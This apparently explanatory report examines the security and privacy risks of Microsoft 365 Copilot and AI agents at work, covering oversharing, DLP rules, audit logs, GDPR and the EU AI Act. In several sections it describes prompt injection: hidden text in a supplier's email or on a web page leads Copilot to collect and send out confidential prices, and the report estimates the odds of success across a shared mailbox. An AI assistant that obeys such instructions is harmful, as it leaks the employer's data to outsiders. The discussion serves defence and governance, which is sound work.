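Employees can also send company data to an AI service themselves, with no attacker involved. In Darktrace's internal research, unusual uploads averaged 75 MB per account over five months, and some accounts averaged the equivalent of more than 200,000 pages. A few very heavy users could raise the 75 MB average well above what a typical account uploads. The average also covers only uploads that Darktrace's software had already flagged as unusual, so it doesn't show how much an average employee sends to AI services.

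Darktrace also found that more than 70% of its customers used generative AI tools. Among customers with one dominant tool, 91% had employees who used other AI services too. Darktrace thinks the other services are likely unapproved, which is often called shadow AI, but a company may well have approved a second tool for its translators or programmers.

The 91% is a share of companies, not employees. If one employee's unapproved use is enough for a company to be counted, the figure could be high even where such use is rare. In a company of 1,000 people who each had a one in 400 chance of using an unapproved service, the chance that at least one did would be 92%. The companies are all Darktrace customers, which pay for security monitoring and may differ from other employers.

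An employer can get a more useful figure from its own network records by measuring how many employees use each AI service and how much they upload. It would then need to check which of those services it has approved, which Darktrace couldn't do for its customers without knowing their policies.

### What security staff report in surveys

Surveys mostly measure how worried people are. Darktrace's launch announcement for SECURE AI, its monitoring product, reported that 76% of the cybersecurity professionals in its 2026 survey were concerned about the security implications of AI agents, and the same share were concerned about third-party generative AI tools. Among security executives, 47% were very or extremely concerned.

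Darktrace's *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a March blog post about the same annual survey, puts concern about agents at 92%, 16 points higher than the announcement does. Neither source explains the difference. The higher figure might include people who were only slightly concerned, or it might cover a different group of respondents, since the post's title refers to security professionals and its text to security leaders. Both sources also omit the number of respondents and the wording of the questions, so an employer can't tell which figure to use.

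In the March post, 61% of security leaders were "most concerned" about exposing sensitive data, 56% about policy violations and 51% about misuse of AI tools. These add up to 168%, so respondents must have been able to choose more than one answer, and "most concerned" doesn't mean they ranked one risk above the rest.

A question about what a company has done is easier to interpret, because respondents probably know whether a policy exists. Only 37% of the security leaders said their organisation had a formal AI policy, slightly fewer than the year before, and 52% said discussions were under way.

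None of these answers is a count of attacks. Someone who has read about EchoLeak may be very concerned without ever having seen a prompt injection, and Darktrace, which sponsored the survey, sells a product that addresses the concern. A better question would be whether the organisation had confirmed, in the past year, that an assistant followed instructions from outside content. The survey would also need a question on whether the organisation keeps the records needed to find out, because a company that never checks its logs would truthfully report no confirmed cases.

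## What the assistant may read: permissions, labels and agents

An attacker who gets past every detector can still steal only what the assistant can read. An employer can't change Copilot's classifiers or its list of approved sites, but it can decide which files Copilot may use. That decision matters even without an attacker, because Copilot may answer an employee's question using a file the employee should never have been able to open.

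### Files that were open but hard to find

Copilot opens only what the signed-in employee can open, but in many companies that is far more than the employee needs, a problem called oversharing. Microsoft attributes most oversharing to configuration mistakes, such as a site open to the whole organisation, a sharing option that defaults to "everyone", or a file whose permissions no longer match those of its site.

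Many overshared files used to be safe because nobody could find them. Suppose the manufacturer's HR manager saved "Comp review v3.docx" on a site open to all staff. To find it, an engineer would have had to know about the site or guess a word in the file. Copilot can also search by meaning. Its semantic index represents passages as lists of numbers, placing passages with similar meanings close together, and returns those closest to the question. An engineer who asks how the company's salaries compare with those of other firms could get figures from the file without knowing it existed.

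Copilot checks the engineer's permissions before using the file, but those permissions are wrong. Microsoft's *Assess and Remediate Data Oversharing for Copilot Readiness* gives a similar HR example and calls oversharing the largest data security risk in deploying Copilot. Behaviour analysis probably wouldn't help, since the engineer asked one ordinary question from his usual desk.

### How much companies overshare

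Most of the measurements come from companies that sell tools for fixing the problem. Varonis' *State of Data Security Report* (2025) covers 1,000 organisations, and in 90% of them sensitive files were open to all employees through Copilot. One such file may be enough to put an organisation in the 90%. The average of more than 25,000 sensitive folders open to everyone per organisation is more useful, although a few very large organisations could raise it. The data came from risk assessments, according to Varonis' *AI is a Ticking Time Bomb for Your Data* (2025). Varonis offers these assessments free to potential customers, and companies that already suspect a problem may be more likely to accept.

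Cyera's *Announcing the Copilot Risk Report* (2026) draws on "hundreds" of Microsoft 365 environments and reports that a typical one has more than 23,000 sensitive files open to every employee. Varonis' figure is similar but counts folders, which can each hold many files.

Concentric AI's *Data Risk Report* (2025) found that 57% of the records its customers shared organisation-wide contained sensitive information. The report doesn't give the number of customers, and it leaves out values below 1,000, which raises its average counts. It also reports that Copilot accessed almost three million sensitive records per customer in a little over 3,000 interactions, or nearly 1,000 records per interaction. Copilot is unlikely to need that many to answer a question, so the count may include records that it never used in an answer.

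These reviews mainly measure what employees could find. A report from ShareGate, which sells Microsoft 365 management software, comes closer to measuring what they did find. According to HCAMag's *AI governance gap exposes sensitive Microsoft 365 data*, nearly one in three organisations using AI in Microsoft 365 had experienced an AI-driven data exposure. In the same report, 93% of IT leaders considered their governance ready for AI. If both figures describe the same organisations, more than a fifth had an exposure and still considered themselves ready, though some may have fixed the problem after the exposure.

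### Removing access or hiding the files

The most thorough remedy is to remove access that employees don't need. This protects a file from Copilot, other assistants and an intruder with a stolen password. Microsoft's *New report on Everyone except external users* announced a tool for August 2026 that lists the individual items shared with everyone in the organisation. Somebody still has to decide what to do about them. At two minutes per folder, one person would need about 833 hours, or five months of full-time work, to review 25,000 folders.

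Administrators can hide whole sites much faster. Restricted Content Discovery hides chosen sites from Copilot, and every company with Microsoft 365 Copilot licences has it, according to Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). Restricted SharePoint Search instead limits Copilot to sites on an approved list.

Neither control changes anyone's permissions, so the engineer could still open the salary file from a link. Microsoft also makes exceptions for files an employee has recently used, so hiding a site might not stop Copilot from reading a price list that Priya opens every week. A third control, restricted access control, limits a site to named groups even if somebody has shared its files more widely.

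### Labels and the rules that depend on them

Microsoft says Copilot won't read a file if its sensitivity label encrypts it and withholds the right to copy text from it. Other labels don't keep Copilot out unless the company adds a DLP rule that blocks it from files with that label. The manufacturer's price list is labelled "Confidential", so a DLP rule for that label would have kept the prices out of Priya's inbox summary even though Copilot was following the attacker's instructions.

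Most companies have labelled too few files for this to work widely. Varonis found labelled files in only one in ten companies. Cyera reports that 97% of sensitive data has no label and that 83% of existing labels are wrong or too weak. If that error rate applies to sensitive files, only about five in 1,000 have a correct label. Cyera sells data classification and judged the labels itself, so the true figure may be higher.

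Cyera also says that about 40% of file types, including images and ZIP archives, can't take a label. Later in the same announcement, it says 40% of files. These are very different measures, because a company may have a few unusual file types and millions of Word documents.

Microsoft offers four kinds of DLP rule for Copilot. The gaps listed in the table come mainly from Microsoft's guide to these rules, but the external email gap is an inference from how the rule identifies a sender.

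| Rule looks for | What it prevents | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled files and emails | Copilot using their content in an answer | Emails sent before 2025, calendar invites, files outside SharePoint and OneDrive |
| Sensitive data in a prompt, such as a card number | Copilot answering the prompt | Files uploaded with the prompt |
| Sensitive data in a prompt, before a web search | Copilot searching the web for that prompt | Uploaded files; malicious text on the pages found |
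| Email from outside domains | Copilot using the email at all | Outside text that a colleague forwards |

The rule for labelled items hides their content but not their existence. Office 365 IT Pros tested it with a confidential email about an invented "Project Bunny". Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but couldn't disclose the content. Blocked items can also appear among an answer's sources, so a file called "Sale of Leeds plant.docx" would reveal sensitive information through its name alone.

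Changes to a rule can take up to four hours to reach Copilot, so an administrator who discovers an attack in progress can't count on a new rule to stop it.

The web search rule limits what Copilot sends out, not what it reads. If Priya pasted a customer's passport number into a question, Copilot would answer from internal sources without searching the web. If she asked a harmless question, a search could still bring back a page with hidden instructions. An administrator would have to turn off web search to prevent that.

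Assistants from other companies may not follow these rules. Microsoft warns that some connect to SharePoint by copying files out of the employer's Microsoft 365 system, while others query the files as needed. A copy could keep its old permissions for a while after the employer restricts access to the original. Microsoft is comparing competitors with its own product, but an employer can check the claim by removing a test account's access to a harmless file and asking the other assistant about it from that account.

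### Keeping external email out

The external email rule is the most direct protection against the attack on Priya, but it is still in preview and off by default. In November, Microsoft moved the general release from January to June 2027 (*DLP to restrict processing external emails in M365 Copilot and Copilot Chat*, 2026).

Office 365 IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) describes a test in which a data loss prevention (DLP) rule kept Copilot from finding a message from Google about payments, though the message stayed in the inbox. The rule also applies to old email, so an employee who repeats last week's question may get a different answer. Since July, Copilot can display a standard notice that a company policy restricted some content, according to Microsoft (2026). Without the notice, an employee might conclude that the email doesn't exist.

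The rule treats a sender as external if their domain isn't on the company's own list of accepted domains. If sister companies have separate Microsoft 365 systems, Copilot would ignore email between them, even if they have formally linked the systems. But if a colleague forwarded the supplier's email to Priya, the email and its hidden text would presumably count as internal.

Office 365 IT Pros suggests using an administrative unit (a defined group of accounts) to apply the rule only to likely targets, such as executives. But Microsoft's guide states that DLP rules for Copilot don't support administrative units. The guide doesn't list the external email rule and may be out of date, so an administrator should test this restriction with two accounts before relying on it.

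### Shared mailboxes

Shared mailboxes, such as the manufacturer's purchasing address, have become easier to use with Copilot. Handsontek's *Delegate mailbox access for emails in M365 Copilot* reports that Copilot began supporting delegated mailboxes, where one person manages another's email, in late September 2025. Microsoft then announced in *Copilot Chat available in shared and delegate mailboxes* (2026) that employees would gain access to Copilot Chat directly in shared and delegated mailboxes between April and June. It lists support desks, HR and finance among the teams that would benefit. These teams also handle a lot of private data and receive many emails from strangers.

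Nobody has to set anything up. Copilot respects permissions for individual folders, and Microsoft advises companies to review them.

An outsider who writes to a shared address may reach many assistants with one email. If n employees' assistants each read it, and each has an independent probability p of following its instructions, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 12 buyers and a 2% probability of success per attempt, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about 22% if the attempts are independent. In practice they aren't, because the assistants may run the same model and read the same text, although employees ask different questions and the wording may affect the outcome. Each assistant also has its own user's permissions, so the email could reach anything that any of the 12 can read, including the purchasing director's files.

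According to Microsoft's current help page, Copilot Chat in Outlook can't send email from a shared mailbox. This removes one way to get stolen data out, but others remain, such as an image address in the answer.

Investigators also have more places to search, because Copilot saves each conversation to the user's own account. The 12 buyers' conversations would be in 12 separate mailboxes, not in the shared one.

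The external email rule is a poor fit for these mailboxes because a support desk's email comes almost entirely from customers, so Copilot would have little left to summarize. Removing people who no longer need the mailbox is less disruptive, as is moving sensitive correspondence to a folder that only two or three users can open.

### Confidential emails that Copilot summarized anyway

In early 2026, the DLP rule for labelled email failed for weeks with no attacker involved. Microsoft (2025) had announced only in June 2025 that it was extending the rule to email.

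Copilot Chat summarized emails labelled confidential, even at companies with a DLP rule to prevent it. Customers first reported the problem on January 21, according to Office 365 IT Pros. In a service advisory published on February 3 (CW1226324), Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up messages in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders did not appear to be affected.

The Stack's *28 days later copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore* reports that Microsoft found the cause and began deploying a fix within three hours of logging the problem. But Microsoft's first alert described the problem only as Copilot "improperly summarizing email messages", and the advisory went largely unnoticed until BleepingComputer reported it two weeks later. On February 18, Microsoft said it was contacting some of the affected users. By February 20 the fix had reached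 most affected systems, according to TechInformed, and Microsoft expected to finish by February 24. It later said it had deployed the change worldwide for enterprise customers.

Microsoft did not disclose how many companies or emails were involved, or when the defect began. The Stack points out that January 21 could be the date of a faulty update or just of the first complaint.

Microsoft told ITPro, in *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see." This is plausible because users had written the emails themselves. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* assumes that Copilot could also read incoming messages in the same threads, but the user would normally have received those too.

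Microsoft added that its "access controls and data protection policies remained intact". This was true of the access controls but misleading about the policies, because the DLP rules were still in the settings but Copilot didn't follow them.

Controlling who can read an email is not the only reason a company may want to keep Copilot away from it. The rule also limits what a prompt injection can reach. During the fault, hidden text in an incoming email could in principle have made Copilot collect a director's confidential drafts. There is no evidence that this happened, but companies that relied on the rule when they accepted the risk of injection had less protection than they thought.

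Companies could have looked for the fault in their audit records. An entry that showed Copilot reading a confidential email, but named no blocking policy, would have been worth investigating. But with the default retention of 180 days, the last records from the period expired in August 2026.

A simpler approach would have been to put a labelled test email with a distinctive invented name in each mail folder and ask Copilot about it every week. Office 365 IT Pros says Sent Items seems an obvious folder for Microsoft to have tested.

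### Whose permissions an agent uses

Copilot in Outlook works with Priya's permissions, but an agent may work with someone else's. In that case, the usual assurance that an attacker can reach only what the user can reach no longer holds.

In Copilot Studio, an agent's builder can choose whether a tool signs in as the user or as the builder. Suppose the purchasing director builds an agent that answers questions about orders, connects it to the purchasing system with his own account and shares it with the whole company. A warehouse worker could ask about contracts that only the director may open, and the purchasing system would record a permitted request from the director.

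If the builder also lets people use the agent without signing in, no user's permissions can apply, so the agent has to use the builder's credentials or its own. Anyone who finds the agent's address can then ask it questions without leaving an audit record.

Scheduled agents run with no user present to notice a strange result, and Cowork's advance approvals can also remove the confirmation step. An agent that starts whenever an email arrives is even riskier, because an outsider can choose when it runs and what it reads.

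Giving the agent its own identity solves some of these problems. Administrators can give it access to only the files it needs, find its actions in the logs under its own name and block it without locking an employee out. But an agent that serves several teams may need access to all their files. Anyone on one team can then use it to obtain the other teams' files, unless it checks who is asking.

### Inventory, owners and approval

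An employer can't review these settings for an agent it doesn't know about. Microsoft's Agent 365 is built around a registry of a company's agents, which can include agents from other makers. It works with Entra, which gives agents their identities, and lets administrators control what they can access or block them. The entry an investigator would want for each agent covers

- its purpose and the employee responsible for it,
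- whose credentials each tool uses,
- which files and mailboxes it can read,
- who can use it, and whether they have to sign in, and
- what starts it and what it can change or send.

Knowing which employee is responsible for an agent matters most when something goes wrong or somebody leaves. For example, Asböck could not trace who had deployed an agent by mistake. Varonis found that 88% of organisations had accounts that were no longer in use but still enabled, an average of 15,000 each. If a former employee built an agent with such an account, the agent could keep running with that person's access.

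Approval should be stricter for riskier agents, or employees will wait weeks for one that searches the staff handbook. Willison's three conditions are a reasonable dividing line. An agent that reads private data, takes in outside content and can send information out should need approval from the security team. A manager could approve an agent that lacks at least one of the three. An agent that only reads the handbook may later gain an email tool, so any change to an agent's tools, credentials or audience should require a new approval. Administrators should periodically compare the current settings with the approved ones, because the audit log has failed to record some of these changes.

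Microsoft's 2026 training slides list Restricted Content Discovery for agents as well as sites, along with an Agent Insights report. These help an administrator limit what agents can find, but someone still has to judge whether a particular agent is worth its risk.

### What tighter access costs

Each restriction reduces risk but also makes the assistant less useful. The table compares how four of them affect Priya and the intruder in her supplier's mailbox.

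| Restriction | What Priya loses | What the intruder loses |
|---|---|---|
| Removing access to files she never uses | Almost nothing | Those files |
| Keeping Copilot out of confidential files | Help with comparing supplier prices | The prices, if the label is right and the rule works |
| Keeping external email out of Copilot | Suppliers' messages in her summaries | The direct email route |
| Turning off web search | Answers about markets and new suppliers | Nothing in this attack, but a web page could no longer carry one |

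Unused access is the obvious access to remove first. Priya gains nothing from it, and an attacker can use it as easily as the access she needs. But the employer can misjudge what people use, and Microsoft warns that tightening permissions may affect employees who had come to rely on overly broad access. The employer can use the audit log to list the sites Copilot has opened for each team over several months, although files that employees opened themselves are in other records.

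Blocking the assistant from confidential files is probably the best trade-off for the manufacturer. Priya could still ask for an inbox summary and would open the price list herself when she needed it. Blocking external email would protect more, but a buyer spends much of her day on suppliers' messages. That restriction makes more sense for a director whose assistant mainly summarizes internal reports.

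Employers can estimate how much a DLP rule for Copilot would disrupt work by first running it in simulation mode, which shows what the rule would match without enforcing it. If a week's simulation for the purchasing team matched three files, the rule would hardly disturb anyone. If it matched something in half of the team's requests, the employer should check whether the labels are too broad before turning the rule on.

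## Who may read the prompts and who answers for failures

An investigator who knows what Priya asked for can see that the price list was out of place. Copilot's audit record doesn't contain her request, which is in a hidden folder of her mailbox with everything else she has typed to Copilot. Suppose that in the same week she asked Copilot to draft a request for shorter hours during medical treatment, and then asked it how to complain about her manager. An analyst who opens the folder to investigate the supplier's email can read both prompts.

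Detectors also work better with the text, as Zavrak's tests on agents showed. An employer therefore has to decide who may read prompts, for what reason and for how long.

A program can scan prompts without anyone reading them, so employees' privacy depends largely on how often someone reads the prompts after an alarm. In the invented company with 10,000 employees, each person asks five questions a day, or 1,100 in a working year of 220 days. If the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of retrieved items and analysts open the conversation behind every alarm, they will read about 43 of each employee's questions a year. At a rate of 0.001%, they will read fewer than one per employee every two years.

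### What European data protection law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats prompts and audit records as personal data because they relate to an identifiable employee. An employer may still read them if it has a legal basis and a specific purpose that makes reading them necessary. "Finding out whether Copilot followed hidden instructions on 12 November" is specific enough, but "security" is too broad because it would justify opening almost anything.

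Data protection law can also require an employer to check its logs. *Konsekvensanalyse vedrørende databeskyttelse* (2026), an assessment of Copilot by the Danish government agency Økonomistyrelsen, cites a February 2024 decision against a municipality. In that decision, Denmark's data protection authority said that adequate security normally includes regular spot checks of the log to confirm that staff open only the data they need for their work.

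The legal basis for reading employees' prompts depends on the employer. Danish authorities can rely on their legal duties and public tasks, while a private company would usually rely on its "legitimate interests", which it has to weigh against those of its employees. The Danish regulator accepted this basis when an insurer recorded customer calls to train its staff, partly because the information about employees was likely to be limited and harmless. A prompt about medical treatment is neither limited nor harmless, and the GDPR sets extra conditions for health data. Asking for consent rarely helps, since employees can't easily refuse their employer.

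Employees must know beforehand that the employer logs their use of Copilot and may check it. They can also ask for a copy of their stored conversations, which Økonomistyrelsen says administrators can find by searching the mailbox.

If the processing is likely to create a high risk for people, the employer first has to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). It must contain

- a description of the processing and its purposes,
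- a judgement of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate,
- the risks to the people concerned, and
- the measures that will reduce those risks.

A DPIA for Copilot doesn't automatically cover a product that monitors Copilot's users. The Danish DPIA covers internal casework, an internal support chat and help with citizens' cases, and it explicitly excludes profiling. Software that scores each employee's behaviour would probably need its own assessment.

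The GDPR also requires the employer to delete data it no longer needs. IBD (2025), the information security service for Dutch municipalities, advised them to limit unnecessary storage of prompts and replies. But an investigator may need old records if an intrusion is discovered months later. One compromise is to keep the audit records for a year and the text of prompts and replies for a much shorter time, and to suspend deletion for accounts under investigation.

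Access to the text can also come in stages:

1. Software scans the prompts and retrieved items. When it raises an alarm, the analyst receives the audit record without the text.
2. If the record doesn't settle the matter, the analyst requests one conversation and gives a reason.
3. Someone outside both the security team and the employee's management, such as the data protection officer, approves or refuses.
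4. The analyst reads the conversation, and the system logs that access.

The flag on the supplier's email would justify opening Priya's 08:41 conversation but not her other conversations that week. Investigators can't wait for approval during an attack, so the employer would also need an emergency procedure, with a review the next day. These limits don't work if ten administrators already have eDiscovery permissions to export any conversation.

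### Works councils, and New York for comparison

In some European countries, elected employee representatives have to agree to monitoring. German works councils have a right of co-determination over technical systems for monitoring behaviour or performance, and the courts apply this to any system capable of such monitoring. Dutch law requires the works council's consent for similar systems. Copilot's audit log fits both descriptions, even if the employer only wants to find attackers. A works agreement can specify who may read prompts and forbid their use in performance reviews.

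According to *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed* (Kimmijser, 2026), Microsoft introduced Copilot's Workplace Harm filter in dialogue with works councils around the world. The filter helps prevent Copilot from judging employees based on workplace messages, so Copilot shouldn't tell a manager which buyer seems least motivated. A manager with the right permissions can still read the buyers' prompts. The trade publication PPC Land reported in September 2025 that Microsoft had published only four sentences about the filter's purpose.

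New York State requires much less of employers. Since May 2022, private employers there that monitor email or internet use have had to notify new employees in writing and get their acknowledgement. The statute doesn't require an impact assessment, a retention limit or anyone's agreement. If Priya worked in New York, the manufacturer could satisfy the statute with a signed form and then read all her prompts, although federal labour law would still restrict spying on employees who organise together.

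### Whether behaviour analysis is high-risk under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI systems with certain uses. Its employment category includes systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the duties for this category start on 2 December 2027. It is unclear whether they will apply to security software that compares employees' current behaviour with their usual patterns.

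Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), whether software is high-risk depends on the purpose its provider intends. Having an analyst review every alert doesn't change the classification.

There is a good case for classing some of these products as high-risk. Sentinel compares employees with their peers, and its results can help analysts identify an insider threat. The draft's examples include tools that monitor behaviour or affect termination, according to DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*. A provider can normally claim an exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks, but not if the system profiles people. The AI Act adopts the GDPR's definition of profiling, which covers automated evaluation of a person's reliability, behaviour or location.

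A provider could reply that its product protects accounts. The Act refers to systems that "monitor and evaluate" workers, and while a sign-in from a new device may reveal an intruder, it doesn't show how well Priya does her job. The draft distinguishes cybersecurity components from safety components in its discussion of critical infrastructure, so the distinction doesn't settle the employment question.

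The answer probably differs between products. A detector that reads incoming email for hidden instructions doesn't evaluate workers, but a product that ranks employees by how likely they are to steal data comes much closer to doing so. Microsoft's limit of 50 events an hour may not count as AI, because the Act's definition requires a system to infer how to produce its output.

How an employer uses the product can also change the answer. If the manufacturer bought a security tool and used its scores in appraisals, it could take on the provider's legal duties by changing the tool's intended purpose. The Danish assessment points out the same rule for Copilot. If the manufacturer linked the scores to an HR system that helped decide dismissals, the two would count as a single system under the draft. Before using a high-risk system at work, an employer must inform the affected workers and their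 representatives.

The draft isn't binding. The consultation closed on 23 July 2026, and the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to the compliance company Secure Privacy. A buyer can already ask the provider how it classifies its product and why. Under the Act, the provider's sales material also counts as evidence of the product's intended purpose.

### What formal assessments of Copilot found

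The consultancy Privacy Company has assessed Copilot several times for the Dutch government and SURF, the IT cooperative for Dutch education and research. For its 2025 update, testers used Copilot on Windows, macOS and the web and intercepted the network traffic. They found 208 types of telemetry events, which are technical reports that software sends to its maker.

The original assessment, published in December 2024, identified four high risks. SLM Rijk's *M365 Copilot DPIA en FRAIA* (2024), a memo from the government's office for managing large software suppliers, attributes them mainly to Microsoft's lack of transparency. People couldn't fully exercise their right to see their data, and organisations had too little control over the data Microsoft said it needed to run the service. According to the memo, government bodies couldn't yet use Copilot lawfully, but they could continue small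 pilots. VO Council's *SURF advises against using Microsoft 365 Copilot for now* (2024) gave schools similar advice. Amsterdam cancelled a planned pilot, according to PONT Data&Privacy.

Microsoft then made several commitments to the Dutch government, including one on data retention due by April 4, 2025. Privacy Company's *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025) lowered the assessment to two medium and nine low risks, and SURF replaced its negative advice with a recommendation of restraint. Kimmijser, who works for Microsoft, reports that the reassessment in May 2026 left both the advice and the two medium risks unchanged.

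One of these is that Copilot produces inaccurate personal data. In a test PPC Land describes, Copilot suggested five recent scientific papers with different titles but gave the same source for all of them. The other is that Microsoft keeps pseudonymised diagnostic data for up to 18 months. Microsoft says that it complies with the GDPR on both points and that the diagnostic data doesn't include customer data.

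The lower ratings partly reflect changes to Copilot, but Privacy Company warns that the low risks are low only if organisations take the recommended measures, such as blocking access to Bing. It couldn't yet verify some of Microsoft's improvements.

The Danish assessment used an international standard for DPIAs and rated 11 risks by likelihood and severity. It concluded that the overall risk would be low to medium after countermeasures, so authorities didn't have to consult the regulator first. But it assumes that each authority has effective, up-to-date access controls, and the figures on oversharing suggest that many organisations lack them.

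One of its countermeasures would create more monitoring by having authorities track how often caseworkers overrule Copilot's draft decisions. A very low figure may mean that nobody is checking the drafts. This is a sensible protection for citizens, but managers could also use figures for individual caseworkers to see how diligently each one works.

A favourable DPIA is weak evidence that an assistant can resist attacks. None of the 11 risks in the Danish assessment involves an outsider steering Copilot with hidden text, although authorities must separately assess the security of their own use. PONT Data&Privacy notes that the original Dutch assessment covered privacy but not the risk to business secrets, so the theft of the manufacturer's prices would largely fall outside it.

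### Public bodies that restricted an assistant

The US House of Representatives banned its staff from using Copilot in March 2024. Reuters' *US Congress bans staff use of Microsoft's AI Copilot, Axios reports* (2024) attributes the ban to the threat of House data leaking to cloud services the House had not approved. According to The Decoder, the ban covered the commercial version, while a government version was still under review.

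The House reversed course in September 2025. Axios' *Microsoft Copilot AI lands in the House* (2025) reports that the House would make up to 6,000 licences available for a year, after technical staff had tested the products since June. A limited number of people in each office would get the version that can connect to email and files. The parts of the announcement that Axios published promise "heightened legal and data protections" but don't describe them, and the Speaker emphasised savings. Better terms could address the original worry about where the data goes, but they wouldn't stop an injected email like the one EchoLeak had demonstrated three months earlier.

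In February 2026, the European Parliament disabled built-in AI features, including writing assistants, on the devices of members and staff. The Next Web's *The European Parliament pulls back AI from its own devices* (2026) reports that the Parliament's IT department couldn't guarantee the safety of the data. The Parliament acted as a precaution, and the OECD's *European Parliament Disables AI Functions on Lawmakers' Devices Over Security Concerns* (2026) records no actual harm.

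Some objections to an assistant have little to do with its security. When the Dutch benefits agency UWV chose Copilot, members of parliament asked in May 2026 about European control over data, dependence on one supplier and privacy (Tweede Kamer, 2026).

### Sending prompts to a monitoring provider

A monitoring provider is one more company that may hold employees' prompts. If Priya had used a Copilot Studio agent to draft her request for shorter hours, the recent chat history could include that request when the agent next proposed a tool call. The provider would then receive a note about her health to check, say, a calendar entry.

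A provider may store this data in another region under its own policies, so Microsoft leaves the customer to check that the provider's terms meet the law. A European employer therefore can't rely on Microsoft's promises about where Copilot data stays. If the provider sends the data outside the European Economic Area, the GDPR requires a recognised safeguard, such as standard contractual clauses approved by the European Commission.

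The employer can disconnect the provider at any time, but this only stops new data from reaching it, so the contract has to cover the data the provider already holds.

| Subject | Questions for the provider | Why they matter |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | How long do you keep prompts and tool inputs? Can you log only metadata? When do you delete everything after the contract ends? | After a blocked theft, the stolen prices may still be in the provider's log |
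| Training | Do you use our text to train or test detectors? Can we refuse? | Real business email is valuable for reducing false alarms |
| Subcontractors | Who else hosts or analyses the text, and in which countries? How much notice do we get of a change? | The detector may run on another company's model |
| Breach notice | How many hours after discovering a breach will you tell us? Will you also report outages and missing records? | An employer normally has 72 hours to notify the regulator once it knows of a breach |

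Subcontractors can change after the employer has finished its DPIA. *Anthropic Becomes Microsoft Subprocessor* (2026), a post on a data protection consultant's blog, describes such a change at Microsoft in January 2026. According to the post, Microsoft's contract typically gives customers 30 days to object and treats the change as accepted if they don't. Someone at the employer has to read the notices of these changes and update the assessment.

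The contract needs a separate clause on missing records. The GDPR requires a provider that handles data for an employer to report personal data breaches without undue delay, but a gap in a log may not count as one. Microsoft decided not to tell customers about Copilot's missing audit entries, so an employer can't assume it will hear about such a fault.

### Dividing responsibility for failures

Under the GDPR, the employer answers to regulators and to the people whose data it uses, even when other companies process that data. Microsoft (2025) states in its DPIA template for public bodies that customers remain responsible for meeting the legal requirements. SURF describes its assessments as advice and leaves final responsibility with each institution. The companies that process the data are liable for breaking their own obligations, but liability for a commercial loss, such as the theft of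 supplier prices, depends mostly on the contracts.

The table suggests a division based on what each party can control.

| Failure | Assistant's maker | Monitoring provider | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed attack | Repairs the weakness and closes the route the data took | Shows what its detector received and why it raised no alarm | Limits what the assistant can read and send |
| Silent fault | Tells customers which records or controls failed, and on which dates | Reports outages and lost connections | Tests logs and alerts, and chooses what happens when a check fails |
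| Wrongful block | Applies the verdict correctly and informs the user | Explains the verdict and corrects the detector | Decides which actions to block and who can release them |

A single missed attack doesn't prove that the provider was negligent, because the underlying weakness has no complete fix, as David C explains in an article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. A contract can instead specify a test, with a minimum detection rate and a maximum false positive rate on email like the employer's own. The employer also needs a plan for attacks that get past the detector. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, similarly calls for contingency processes for failures in third-party AI systems that an organisation considers high-risk.

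Silent faults are harder for the employer to discover. Only Microsoft could have known exactly when Copilot stopped applying the rule on confidential email, so Microsoft was best placed to warn customers. But if a provider's service goes down and an agent continues unchecked because nobody changed the default, the employer shares the blame. Microsoft documents that setting, and the employer could have tested it.

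A wrongful block can cost money too. Suppose the monitoring provider mistakenly blocks a payment file that Priya's agent is sending to the manufacturer's outside accountant, and a supplier goes unpaid. The provider made the mistake, but the manufacturer chose to have such messages blocked and should have named someone who could release them.

The harm is greater if the alarm points to an employee. A behaviour score doesn't show intent, so the employer should have a person examine the evidence and hear the employee's explanation before acting. The GDPR also restricts decisions that software makes alone when they have serious effects. To settle any later dispute, the employer will need a dated record of its settings, its tests and the provider's verdicts, kept separately from the provider's logs.
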